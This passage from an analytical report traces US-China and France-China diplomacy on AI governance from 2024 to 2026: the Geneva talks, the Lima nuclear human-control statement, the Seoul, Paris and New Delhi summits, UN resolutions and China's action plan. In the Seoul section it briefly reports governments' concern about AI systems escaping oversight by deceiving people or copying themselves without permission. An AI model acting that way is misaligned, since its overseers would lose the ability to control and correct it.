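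Both governments seemed to want another meeting. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in continuing the talks. China-US Focus wrote that the two sides might discuss, for example, how each aligns frontier AI systems with human values.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to the Chinese press release, as reported in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue. The release gave no date, and Xinhua reported in China Daily (2024) that the round would take place "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions a discussion of "next steps" on AI safety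 and risk, but not a second round.

China announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a second round of talks, but the United States did not confirm this in its readout, and neither government published a date. In their readouts of the November 2024 meeting between Biden and Xi, both governments praised the dialogue on AI, but neither mentioned another session. No second round had taken place when Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

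In these texts, neither side gives a public reason for the end of the talks. The Asia Society says that the channel "did not survive the U.S. political transition" because generalists in the White House and the diplomatic service ran it, and no technical agency with authority over AI models was there to continue the work when they left. RSIS had warned a week after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

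The change of president cannot fully explain why there was no second meeting, because Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to hold one. They conducted other business with China in that time, including preparations for a summit. Either the two governments could not agree on an agenda or neither gave the talks much priority. The sparse August accounts are consistent with both possibilities.

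### Lima: humans and the nuclear decision

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same sentence with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

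The wording is so close that officials must have agreed on it in advance. Lima therefore came nearer than Geneva to level two, acceptance of the same text, although the governments again published separate readouts rather than a joint statement. Unlike most results of the talks, the nuclear sentence has the same meaning in the American and Chinese accounts.

The two governments' accounts of the surrounding sentences match less well. The White House reported that the leaders had also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and had stressed prudence in developing military AI. China's main readout contains none of this. It mentions international cooperation and "AI for good for all" before turning to nuclear weapons. But *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), by the spokesperson of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs,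 appeared on the ministry's website a few hours later and includes all the missing points in nearly the American wording. China had accepted the language on AI risk but left it out of its most prominent account, so anyone who compared only the main readouts would wrongly conclude that China had rejected it.

In the Chinese text given by Han and Yang of Xinhua, the nuclear clause comes at the end of a long sentence about AI governance, while the ministry's English version makes it a separate sentence. Neither the White House nor the ministry explicitly wrote that AI must not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The context implies it, and Xinhua's short English report *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) says that humans should have control "instead of AI".

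#### Why it took so long

The United States had made the same commitment by itself in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it. China first made such a statement in Lima, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described months of reported Chinese resistance.

Sullivan would not explain the change. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", he told reporters, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). When a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that also dealt with AI and nuclear launches, Sullivan said they would have to ask Beijing why.

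China's general attitude to nuclear talks probably explains much of the delay. In early 2024 it had about 500 warheads against roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile, according to an estimate cited by RSIS, and it has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should make the first concessions. In July 2024 it also suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi may have found an agreement between the two presidents easier to accept than a text drafted by other governments, and it did not require him to say anything about the size of China's arsenal. Some participants in unofficial US-China dialogues believe their meetings helped prepare the agreement.

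#### What it leaves out

The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. The statement does not restrict AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or the choice of targets. Suppose an AI system that monitors satellite data mistakes a rocket launch for an attack, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a nuclear strike. The order would comply with the statement because a human made the decision, even though the AI system's error led to it.

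The statement also does not define human control, so an officer who studies the evidence and one who approves whatever a computer recommends could both satisfy it. It does not cover cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or, apart from the general call for prudence, conventional weapons. It has little to do with most of the dangers from frontier AI the two countries had recognised at Bletchley, such as help with biological weapons.

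Sullivan said there was no "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and he presented the statement as a basic principle that the two countries could build on. He said he was not predicting further steps, and he had received no assurance that the incoming administration would honour anything Biden had agreed.

#### Whether anyone can check it

Neither government could tell from outside whether the other was keeping its word on human control of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but to verify human control they would need to examine the software and procedures that a launch order passes through, which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. The state could also change the software after the inspection. China-US Focus had warned in June 2024 that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce, and the Lima readouts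 contain no provisions for verification or enforcement.

The statement therefore falls well short of level four. It may have reached level three, a common safety measure, but that depends on practices that neither government has disclosed. The United States had already committed to human control, so if China had never planned to automate its launch decisions, the statement changed neither government's behaviour. However, China did put on record a position that it had previously avoided taking and would find embarrassing to abandon.

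### Was the talking worth it?

Geopolitechs called the Geneva talks a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but counted them as a success, since the two leading AI powers had met calmly while relations were bad. RSIS valued the talks as a precedent. On this view, officials who have met once can ask each other questions later, perhaps during an emergency, and the lack of agreements at the first session proves little.

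Some evidence supports a less generous view, that Beijing used the talks to complain about chips. Its delegates raised the US restrictions, its readout included the protest, and state media expanded on it the next day. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), one Chinese scholar accused Washington of weaponising AI and another expected American hardliners not to change, though both praised China's willingness to cooperate. Geopolitechs also suggested that China might be tying AI governance to the chip dispute.

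Xi complained to Biden in person about US technology controls at Woodside and again in Lima, where he attacked the "small yard, high fences" policy, the American term for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. He hardly needed a meeting of mid-level officials to make the same complaint. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials raised the matter at every level. In Geneva the protest won no concession, and the Americans raised a grievance of their own. The complaint probably took up time that the delegates could have spent on safety, but it does not seem to have been the main reason for holding the talks or the reason they stopped.

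The case for talking has another weakness, which is that the talks did not continue under Biden. In *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, said the real test would be whether they continued. By early 2025 the American officials who had been in Geneva were out of office, which limited the talks' value as a precedent. The two governments did not resume AI talks until 2026.

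The Lima commitments are the best evidence that the contacts led to something. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judged the results of the talks "modest" and the nuclear statement the most significant of them. It is uncertain how much the Geneva talks contributed. The White House presented the Lima commitments as building on the AI dialogue, but the Geneva delegations included no defence ministry, and only the two presidents could speak on the subject of the nuclear statement. The statement was more likely negotiated in Sullivan's meetings with Wang, which would have gone ahead without separate talks on AI.

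## The 2024 declaration with France and statements with other Western governments

Xi Jinping and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, issued a joint declaration on AI in Paris on 6 May 2024, eight days before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. Xi was on a state visit marking sixty years of diplomatic relations between China and France. (A later Franco-Chinese statement dates the declaration 7 May, presumably because it was already the next day in Beijing.) The declaration was one of four joint statements from the visit, according to *Highlights of the four joint statements released by China and France* (Zhao, 2024).

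Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, carries the full Chinese text as *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024), which consists of a preamble and ten points. In the preamble, the presidents say they are building on their joint statement of April 2023. That earlier statement, published by the Consulate General of France in Hong Kong as *Joint statement by the French Republic and the People's Republic of China* (2023), does not cover AI in its sections on security, trade and culture. The closest subjects are a continuing dialogue on cyber issues and fair treatment for Chinese companies applying for 5G licences.

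In the preamble, China also promises to keep attending the follow-up meetings to Macron's 2023 summit on development finance and to study carefully the pact that came out of it. These promises are unrelated to AI, and Macron evidently used the declaration to advance another of his projects.

### The ten points

Several of the points cover more than one subject, so this table sorts them by their main one.

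| Subject | Points | What the presidents agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and safety | 1, 2, 3, 5 | AI needs both development and safety, with "appropriate" international governance. The two countries will take effective measures against its risks, which are global. Rules should be flexible but protect personal data, users, and people whose work AI systems use. |
| United Nations | 4 | The two countries will promote safe, reliable and trustworthy AI, and build on UN work to make different governance frameworks compatible. |
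| Invitations | 6 | They welcome the Bletchley Declaration. China is willing to attend France's AI summit in 2025 and invites France to a conference in Shanghai in 2024. |
| Cyber security | 7 | Countries, especially developing ones, should get help to defend themselves against cyber threats, including those linked to AI. |
| Development and access | 8, 9, 10 | AI must serve the public interest, help poorer countries and respect many languages and cultures. The two countries are considering its effects on work. |

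The strongest promise on risk is in point 2, where the presidents commit to "effective measures". They don't say what the measures are, who will take them or which risks they mean. A government could satisfy this promise with almost any AI regulation, including one it already had.

Point 7 is more specific. Xi and Macron name cyber threats, as the Bletchley signatories had. They propose strengthening the defences of countries that might be attacked, but nothing that would restrict the models an attacker could use.

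Much of the declaration's language would have suited the Chinese government. The presidents uphold sovereignty and the UN Charter, want to close the digital divide, and endorse "AI for good", a slogan China often uses. In Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance* (2024), Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who helped draft the declaration, said that it was in line with Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

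But Xi and Macron left out several of the Initiative's sharper demands. They do not condemn unilateral coercive measures or exclusive groups, call for open-source release, or propose a new international institution. For the UN's role, they point to two things that already existed: the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, on which Zeng sat, and the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. China left its complaint about American technology restrictions out of the declaration but raised it with the Americans eight days later.

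### Compared with Bletchley

The presidents refer only to "potential and actual risks", in the English of Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), and do not mention catastrophic harm. The Chinese adjective for "actual", *shicun*, can be mistaken for "existential" because philosophers use it for existence, but here it describes risks that are already present. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) translates it as "existing".

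The declaration also doesn't mention loss of control, even in the milder form of Bletchley's "issues of control". This omission is harder to attribute to Chinese reluctance, because Xi's Initiative had called for human control of AI. Either the French did not want such a phrase or neither side thought it belonged in the declaration.

The Bletchley signatories had promised to meet again in 2024, and Xi and Macron name two events, one in France and one in Shanghai. China says it is willing to take part in the French summit and the preparations for it, but for the Shanghai event the text mentions only China's invitation and no French answer. No other promise in the ten points has a deadline. The presidents also did not set up a working group or name officials to carry out the declaration.

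The declaration therefore reached level two, acceptance of the same text, but it contained less about frontier AI than the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries had accepted six months earlier. Point 6 partly makes up for this because Xi welcomed the Bletchley Declaration in it, giving it the support of China's head of state, whereas a vice-minister of science had previously represented China. But he and Macron welcomed it as one of the international community's "efforts" on AI and did not repeat any of its content.

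The presidents' declaration omits catastrophic risk even though Zeng, who was involved on the Chinese side, had signed a 2023 public statement by scientists and company leaders that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng told Global Times that the two countries were aligned "at a fundamental level" on ethics, safety, security and governance. That description is generous, because the declaration's ten points leave most of those terms undefined.

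### One word for safety and security

The translations differ most on the word *anquan*, which in Chinese means both safety and security. In point 1, the presidents agree to promote the development and *anquan* of AI. Xinhua's English version has "development and security", while *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, quotes the phrase as "development and safety".

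English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety, which is about whether a system causes harm through its own behaviour, from security, which is about protecting the system or the state from hostile people. A Western reader who sees "safety" in a declaration on AI may think of models that deceive their developers or help with a biological weapon. A Chinese official may think of those things and also of political stability.

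Chinese regulation uses the word *anquan* broadly. Under a standard for generative AI services that has *anquan* in its title, companies must draw a random sample of 4,000 items from their training data. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and negative information", they must blacklist the source, according to DG Trésor, the economic department of the French finance ministry. The category includes discriminatory content and material that violates "core socialist values". French officials thus knew that China used the word for political censorship, but the declaration does not indicate whether the two presidents meant the same thing by it.

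Other differences are less important. Xinhua writes that the two countries will strengthen states' "cyber capabilities", while Global Times has "network capabilities". The rest of the sentence is about cyber threats, so "network capabilities" does not mean better internet connections.

### What France signed with Canada

Macron signed a comparable text with Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau in Ottawa on 26 September 2024. Canada is a close French partner and a fellow G7 member, so the comparison gives some idea of what France wants in such a declaration when strategic rivalry doesn't constrain it. The Government of Canada (2024) published the English version.

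| Subject | With China, May 2024 | With Canada, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm or loss of control | No mention | No mention |
| Political values | Sovereignty, fundamental rights, the UN Charter | The rule of law, human rights, democratic values |
| Testing of models | No mention | Cooperation on evaluation and safety, with two national agencies expected to contribute |
| Joint research | No mention | A funded call for AI projects |
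| Existing frameworks | The UN advisory body and UNESCO | Mainly the OECD, G7 and G20 |
| Cyber threats | Help for countries to defend themselves | No mention |
| Culture and work | Both | Both |

As the first row shows, the Canadian text mentions neither catastrophic harm nor loss of control. This weakens the obvious explanation for the declaration's mild language on risk, which is that China forced out any mention of catastrophic harm. Macron's declaration with Japan's prime minister, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Déclaration conjointe franco-japonaise sur la coopération dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle*, likewise opens with innovation and competitiveness. The omission of extreme risks therefore probably reflects French priorities at least as much as Chinese resistance.

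Those priorities are easier to see in the Canadian text, where the two leaders list the five themes of Macron's coming summit in Paris: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. All five had already appeared in some form in the declaration with China, whose final three points deal with the public interest, languages and cultures, and work, in that order. The concern about culture is typically French, and in the statement with Trudeau it became a promise to promote the French language in AI. The French probably drafted the three points in the declaration with China, or at least asked for them.

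The differences in values look more like the result of bargaining. Macron and Trudeau call for AI that respects human rights and democratic values, and link this to transparent systems whose makers are accountable. Macron settled for "fundamental rights" in his declaration with Xi, where the phrase comes directly after "sovereignty". The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the Chinese text, although China had accepted it at Bletchley. France gave up more than Britain had, perhaps because either government can veto any phrase in a bilateral text.

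The important practical difference on safety is that the leaders of Canada and France identified who would do the work, which the presidents of France and China did not. Canada was about to open an AI safety institute, and France had announced a national centre for AI evaluation. The two leaders expected these agencies to improve understanding of how to evaluate advanced AI systems and make them safe. That is still only an expectation, but it could lead to level three, a shared safety measure.

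A single comparison is limited evidence. China is not a member of the OECD or the G7, so a Franco-Chinese text could hardly have been based on their principles. In May 2024 China also had no national AI safety institute for France to work with. If it had, France might have offered a testing partnership. Some of the omissions therefore reflect a lack of suitable institutions. But France could still have proposed an exchange between scientists or a joint study, as it had with Canada, and the declaration contains neither.

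### What came of it

The Shanghai conference took place from 4 to 6 July 2024. The organisers of the following year's conference listed Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, among the speakers. This kept the French summit team in contact with its Chinese counterparts, though a conference speech creates no commitments.

China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, to the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He was much more senior than the vice-minister China had sent to Bletchley. Xinhua also reported that Zhang met Macron and told him China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. China and about 60 other countries signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not (RTHK, 2025).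 China therefore kept its most concrete promise from the 2024 declaration, at a higher level than the text required.

Less is documented after Paris. AI reportedly came up when Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, met Macron's diplomatic adviser Emmanuel Bonne in Hangzhou for the two countries' 27th strategic dialogue. The report, *Paris and Beijing eye stronger ties on AI and shared global priorities*, appeared on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so it is weak evidence even that AI was on the agenda.

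Macron made another state visit to China from 3 to 5 December 2025, and he and Xi again issued a statement on global governance. The *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) mentions AI once, in the preamble, which lists the 2024 declaration among the earlier texts it builds on. The five points that follow cover the UN, trade, the world economy and the two countries' roles as hosts of the G7 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. They report no progress on AI and set no new aim for it.

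During the same visit, Xi discussed AI as a business opportunity. He grouped it with biotechnology, digital services and renewable energy as fields for new cooperation, according to MLex's *China, France eye closer cooperation on digital trade, new energy, AI* (2025), which summarizes the Chinese account. This is consistent with the declaration, which was always partly about development, but it suggests that by late 2025 Xi was more interested in pursuing AI's commercial side with France than in a shared approach to its dangers.

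France and China handled climate policy differently from AI. They issued a joint statement on climate and the environment on 5 December 2025, and a working group first met in Beijing less than six months later, on 20 May 2026, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026). The two governments can evidently set up regular work between officials when they want to, but their AI declaration provided for no such group, which left later cooperation on AI dependent on summits and state visits.

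### Germany, the European Union and Britain

On 16 April 2024, three weeks before Macron and Xi published their declaration, German and Chinese officials in Beijing signed a declaration of intent on a narrower subject, automated and connected driving. The subject matters to German carmakers, which sell and develop cars in China and need to know which data they may take out of the country. The German text has little bearing on frontier AI, because a self-driving car is a narrow system whose failures, though they can kill people, are ordinary accidents.

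The European Union discussed AI with China in September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who later went to Paris, chaired a digital dialogue in Beijing. It was mainly an exchange between regulators. The EU was completing its AI Act, and China had just introduced rules for generative AI. When the EU's leaders met Xi in Beijing on 24 July 2025, their joint text was about climate change.

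A joint text with China is easier to agree on for climate than for AI. Governments have negotiated over climate for decades, they agree on how to measure emissions, and both sides belong to a climate treaty. There is no accepted measure of how dangerous an AI system is, and China has joined no treaty on the risks of frontier models. European governments were also still arguing among themselves over how strictly to regulate such models.

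Britain brought China into the Bletchley Declaration, but in Paris in 2025 it declined to sign a statement that China accepted. A government can refuse a text for being too weak as well as for being too strong, so the refusal doesn't mean that Britain had moved further from China on AI risk. Signatures are therefore a poor measure of concern about safety. Counting them in Paris would place China closer to France and Germany than to Britain, whatever each government thought about loss of control.

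### A bridge to China or distance from Washington

One explanation offered for the Franco-Chinese declaration is that France wanted to engage China on safety so that the major AI powers would not develop separate systems of rules. The other is that both governments wanted more independence from the United States.

The declaration's text gives some support to the idea of a bridge. The presidents welcome Bletchley and want different governance frameworks to be interoperable, so that a company or regulator could work with several of them without starting again each time. This reflects a worry about fragmented governance that was common in Paris. Ifri (2025), the French Institute of International Relations, warned of a growing "balkanisation" of AI governance and saw the Paris summit as an unprecedented chance to agree on a shared vision. A summit with that aim needed China, and nine months before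 it took place, the declaration secured Beijing's willingness to attend.

Much of the case for the other explanation comes from China. Global Times reported that experts saw the declaration as a challenge to American dominance. One of them, Liu Baocheng of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said the American attempt "to rule the world with AI" could not last. Xi also put independence first among the qualities he wanted in the relationship with France, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with French President Emmanuel Macron* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The word has a long history in Franco-Chinese diplomacy. France recognised the People's Republic in 1964, fifteen years before the United States did.

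This is good evidence of how Beijing wanted people to see the declaration. It is weaker evidence of Macron's aims. He had long argued that Europe should depend less on the United States, but the declaration doesn't mention the United States or criticise its chip controls. He also welcomed a separate declaration that Washington had signed, and four months later he and Trudeau committed themselves to the principles of the OECD and the G7, to both of which the United States belongs. Any attempt by Macron to form a front against Washington was therefore very cautious.

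The word "safety" makes the 2024 declaration with China sound more ambitious than it was. If Macron had wanted to bring China closer on frontier risks, he could have asked Xi to repeat the Bletchley language on catastrophic harm, which both governments had already accepted, or used Xi's own phrase about human control. The declaration contains neither, but Macron also left such language out of his statement with Canada, so fear of a Chinese refusal is unlikely to be the whole reason.

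A more modest explanation fits better. Macron was preparing a summit, wanted China to attend, and got early support for its themes. China got a Western government to accept much of its language on sovereignty, development and the UN. Trivium China's *Safe AI in the City of Lights* (2024), a consultancy's comment from the day after the visit, placed the declaration in a wider Chinese campaign: "China's all about collaborating on AI governance these days." Both presidents could achieve these aims without settling what they meant by AI safety. Their next joint statement on global governance, issued after Zhang had been to Paris for the summit, is consistent with this explanation because it contained nothing new on AI.

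## Later summits, the United Nations and China's own organisation, 2024 to 2026

Two weeks after Xi and Macron issued their declaration, South Korea and Britain held the second AI summit in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The title changed each time, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and then the AI Impact Summit.

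Governments signed four main texts at these meetings: a leaders' declaration and a separate ministerial statement in Seoul, one text in Paris and one in New Delhi.

| Text | China | United States | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Support for safety institutes and safety research |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Detailed description of severe risks, and a plan to set thresholds |
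| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | A short passage on the earlier summits |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | General support for secure and trustworthy AI |

### Seoul

The leaders of the United States, nine of its allies and close partners, and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which linked the governance of AI to democratic values and human rights. China took no part in the online leaders' session but sent a representative to the ministers' meeting the next day.

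The ministers' statement covers frontier risk in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories, 27 countries and the EU, wrote that AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They saw similar risks in systems that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also agreed to work with companies on thresholds, which the Bletchley signatories had not set. These are the levels of capability at which the risks would become severe without precautions.

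China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, but India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia did. Their signatures show that the statement was open to countries outside the Western alliances. This makes China's absence more significant than its absence from the Bletchley testing agreement, which it may never have been invited to join.

Beijing does not appear to have explained its decision. It may have objected to the statement's support for AI safety institutes, of which China had none at the time, or to thresholds that companies, most of them American, would help set. The meeting also came eight days after the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation had protested about American restrictions. The common text that China declined to accept described loss of control in some detail. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join the separate safety commitments that developers made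 in Seoul.

### Paris and New Delhi

China signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement is mainly about access to AI, innovation, market concentration, jobs and energy use. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep working on was the threat to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation). They did not return to the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on.

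Britain and the United States did not sign the statement, for different reasons. The British government said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (Basu, 2026), reports that US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the American priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety were a hindrance. China could sign easily because the statement dealt largely with subjects from China's own Global AI Governance Initiative and imposed no requirements on Chinese developers.

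About 90 countries and international organisations signed the New Delhi Declaration, including China and the United States, which had not both signed a summit text since Bletchley. Its themes include skills, access to computing power, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. On safety, the signatories supported "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, mentioned voluntary measures by industry, and planned a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. They did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Leading AI companies also made promises at the summit, but these were about publishing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

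The United States signed, but Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led its delegation, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the administration wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

The agenda moved towards development partly because more developing countries were taking part and one of them was the host. Just before the New Delhi summit, Sharma and Munga (2026) wrote in *South-South AI Collaboration* that governments of developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America increasingly saw AI as a practical tool for growth and public services. A health ministry without enough doctors needs a diagnostic program more urgently than it needs protection from a model that might one day evade its developer's control.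 But the change had begun in Paris, under a French president who had left extreme risks out of his statements with China, Canada and Japan, and the new American administration did not want to reverse it.

China and the United States therefore accepted the same summit text again only when it placed very few demands on frontier developers. Both countries were partly responsible for this. In 2024 China declined a strong text that the United States signed, and by 2025 the United States declined even a weak one.

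### The International AI Safety Report

China kept its most specific promise from Bletchley, to support Yoshua Bengio's scientific assessment and nominate an expert. It chose Zeng Yi, who had also worked on the declaration with France. Zeng sat on the advisory panel for the interim report of May 2024, published just before the Seoul summit, and for the first full edition in January 2025. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both scientists at Tsinghua University, were among the senior advisers.

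The report gives Chinese and Western experts a shared summary of the evidence on frontier risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, which is useful because their governments have rarely discussed such evidence in public. But the panel members only commented on drafts, and Bengio's writers had the final say, so a government that nominated a member is not bound by the findings. The writers reported wide disagreement among experts, particularly about loss of control. Beijing could support the project without taking a position on how likely loss of control was.

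The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026, although American officials had been among the main promoters of safety science at Bletchley. China continued its support, which shows that it still considered the subject respectable, but this required very little of Beijing.

### The network of safety institutes

Members of the international network of AI safety institutes work together much more closely than the summit signatories do. In Seoul, the leaders who signed the declaration also agreed to connect their new institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's joint testing comes closer to a shared safety measure than anything else that grew out of the summits. Specialists from the member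 institutes have run the same tests on the same models and compared the results, for example to find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili.

China is not a member of the network. At first it had no obvious candidate because several Chinese institutes worked on AI safety, but none had the role that Britain and the United States had given theirs. In February 2025 a group of these institutes presented a joint association in Paris as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association did not join the network, and the members' public announcements mention no formal role for China, even as an observer.

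Even without such a role, one side can test the other's models. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek releases its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the institute could download them and run the models on its own servers without any Chinese official's agreement. The tests therefore assessed Chinese technology but not compliance with any Chinese promise.

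The network has also changed its emphasis. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China might find it easier to join a technical body concerned with measurement than a group of like-minded governments. But the network's tests can reveal weaknesses that matter for national security, and governments that restrict chip sales to China have reason not to share those results with it.

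### Two UN resolutions

China stayed out of the network but worked with the United States at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The first, led by the United States, passed on 21 March with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The second, led by China, passed on 1 July with more than 140, including the United States. In its readout of the Lima meeting that November, the White House counted this "co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions" among the relationship's achievements.

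| | American resolution, March 2024 | Chinese resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Risk | Countries should encourage developers to find and reduce risks, including before release | Safe and trustworthy AI as a general aim |
| Rights | Strong emphasis on human rights | Human rights, but with more weight on development |
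| Access | Help for developing countries | Help for developing countries, and a fair and "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Scope | Civilian AI | Civilian AI |

General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and co-sponsoring one signals public support without adding any duties. Both governments endorsed both texts, so the resolutions reached level two on the scale of convergence. But neither resolution describes frontier models as a special danger or mentions catastrophic harm, so the governments' agreement at the UN did not cover the risks they had recognised at Bletchley.

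The United States and China agreed on the phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment, but not on what it meant for export controls. China has long used similar language to object to such controls. The United States co-sponsored a resolution containing the phrase and kept its controls in place. An American diplomat could reply that a rule to protect national security is not discrimination, and the resolution does not settle the matter.

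Basu writes that a Group of Friends of some eighty countries and UN entities, led by China and Zambia, tabled the Chinese resolution. The group probably did not table it, because China and Zambia launched the group in December 2024, five months after the vote. The group has since promoted the resolution's aims through seminars and other events, and gives China a standing body of supporters at the UN.

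### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise research without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies and other groups, and first met in July 2026. International law professor Magliveras (2026) points out that neither body can create binding rules and that UN members are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

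China supported both. It had called for them in its Global AI Governance Action Plan a month before the Assembly's decision, and repeated its support at its Shanghai conference in July 2026, where the chair's statement referred to the "central role" of the UN. The United States objected. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. It nevertheless has two American members and two from China.

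Beijing has good reasons to like both bodies. Every UN member has a place in the Dialogue, so developing countries, whose support China has spent decades building, far outnumber the Western allies there. Basu's suggestion that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN may be too strong, since the panel's members don't take instructions from governments and the Assembly often passes texts that China would have written differently. The panel might also publish findings that embarrass Chinese developers.

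Still, neither UN body can require a Chinese company to test a model or give foreign experts access to the results, so China can sincerely support both and still regulate its own frontier developers as it likes. American opposition doesn't prove indifference to risk, because the United States objected mainly to international control. But by 2026 it was refusing to join two international efforts to summarise the science, and China belonged to both.

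### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang presented the Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and proposed an international AI organisation that other countries could join. The Trump administration had published its own AI plan three days earlier. Basu summarises that plan's main contribution to diplomacy as an aim to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies".

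Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as a possible "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua, counts six principles and thirteen actions in the plan and credits it with broad international consensus. The conference issued the plan, but no government had to sign it, so its wording commits only China.

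Most of the thirteen actions concern development, including digital infrastructure, data, energy, industry and training for poorer countries. One action, on safety, calls for countries to assess risks promptly, manage AI systems according to how dangerous they are, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and respond to emergencies together. These measures are quite close to the work of the Western safety institutes. China also wants safer and more transparent models, and international platforms for exchanging good practice.

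The plan is therefore more practical about safety than the 2023 Initiative, but it sets no deadlines, assigns nobody to run the tests and doesn't single out the most capable models. Like the Initiative, it names the UN as the proper place for global governance. It calls the UN the "main channel", the same phrase China had used in Geneva.

### The Shanghai statement of 2026

China was more explicit about frontier models a year later. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the English text of a document that China issued as host of the Shanghai conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July. Four of its fifteen points are mainly about risk:

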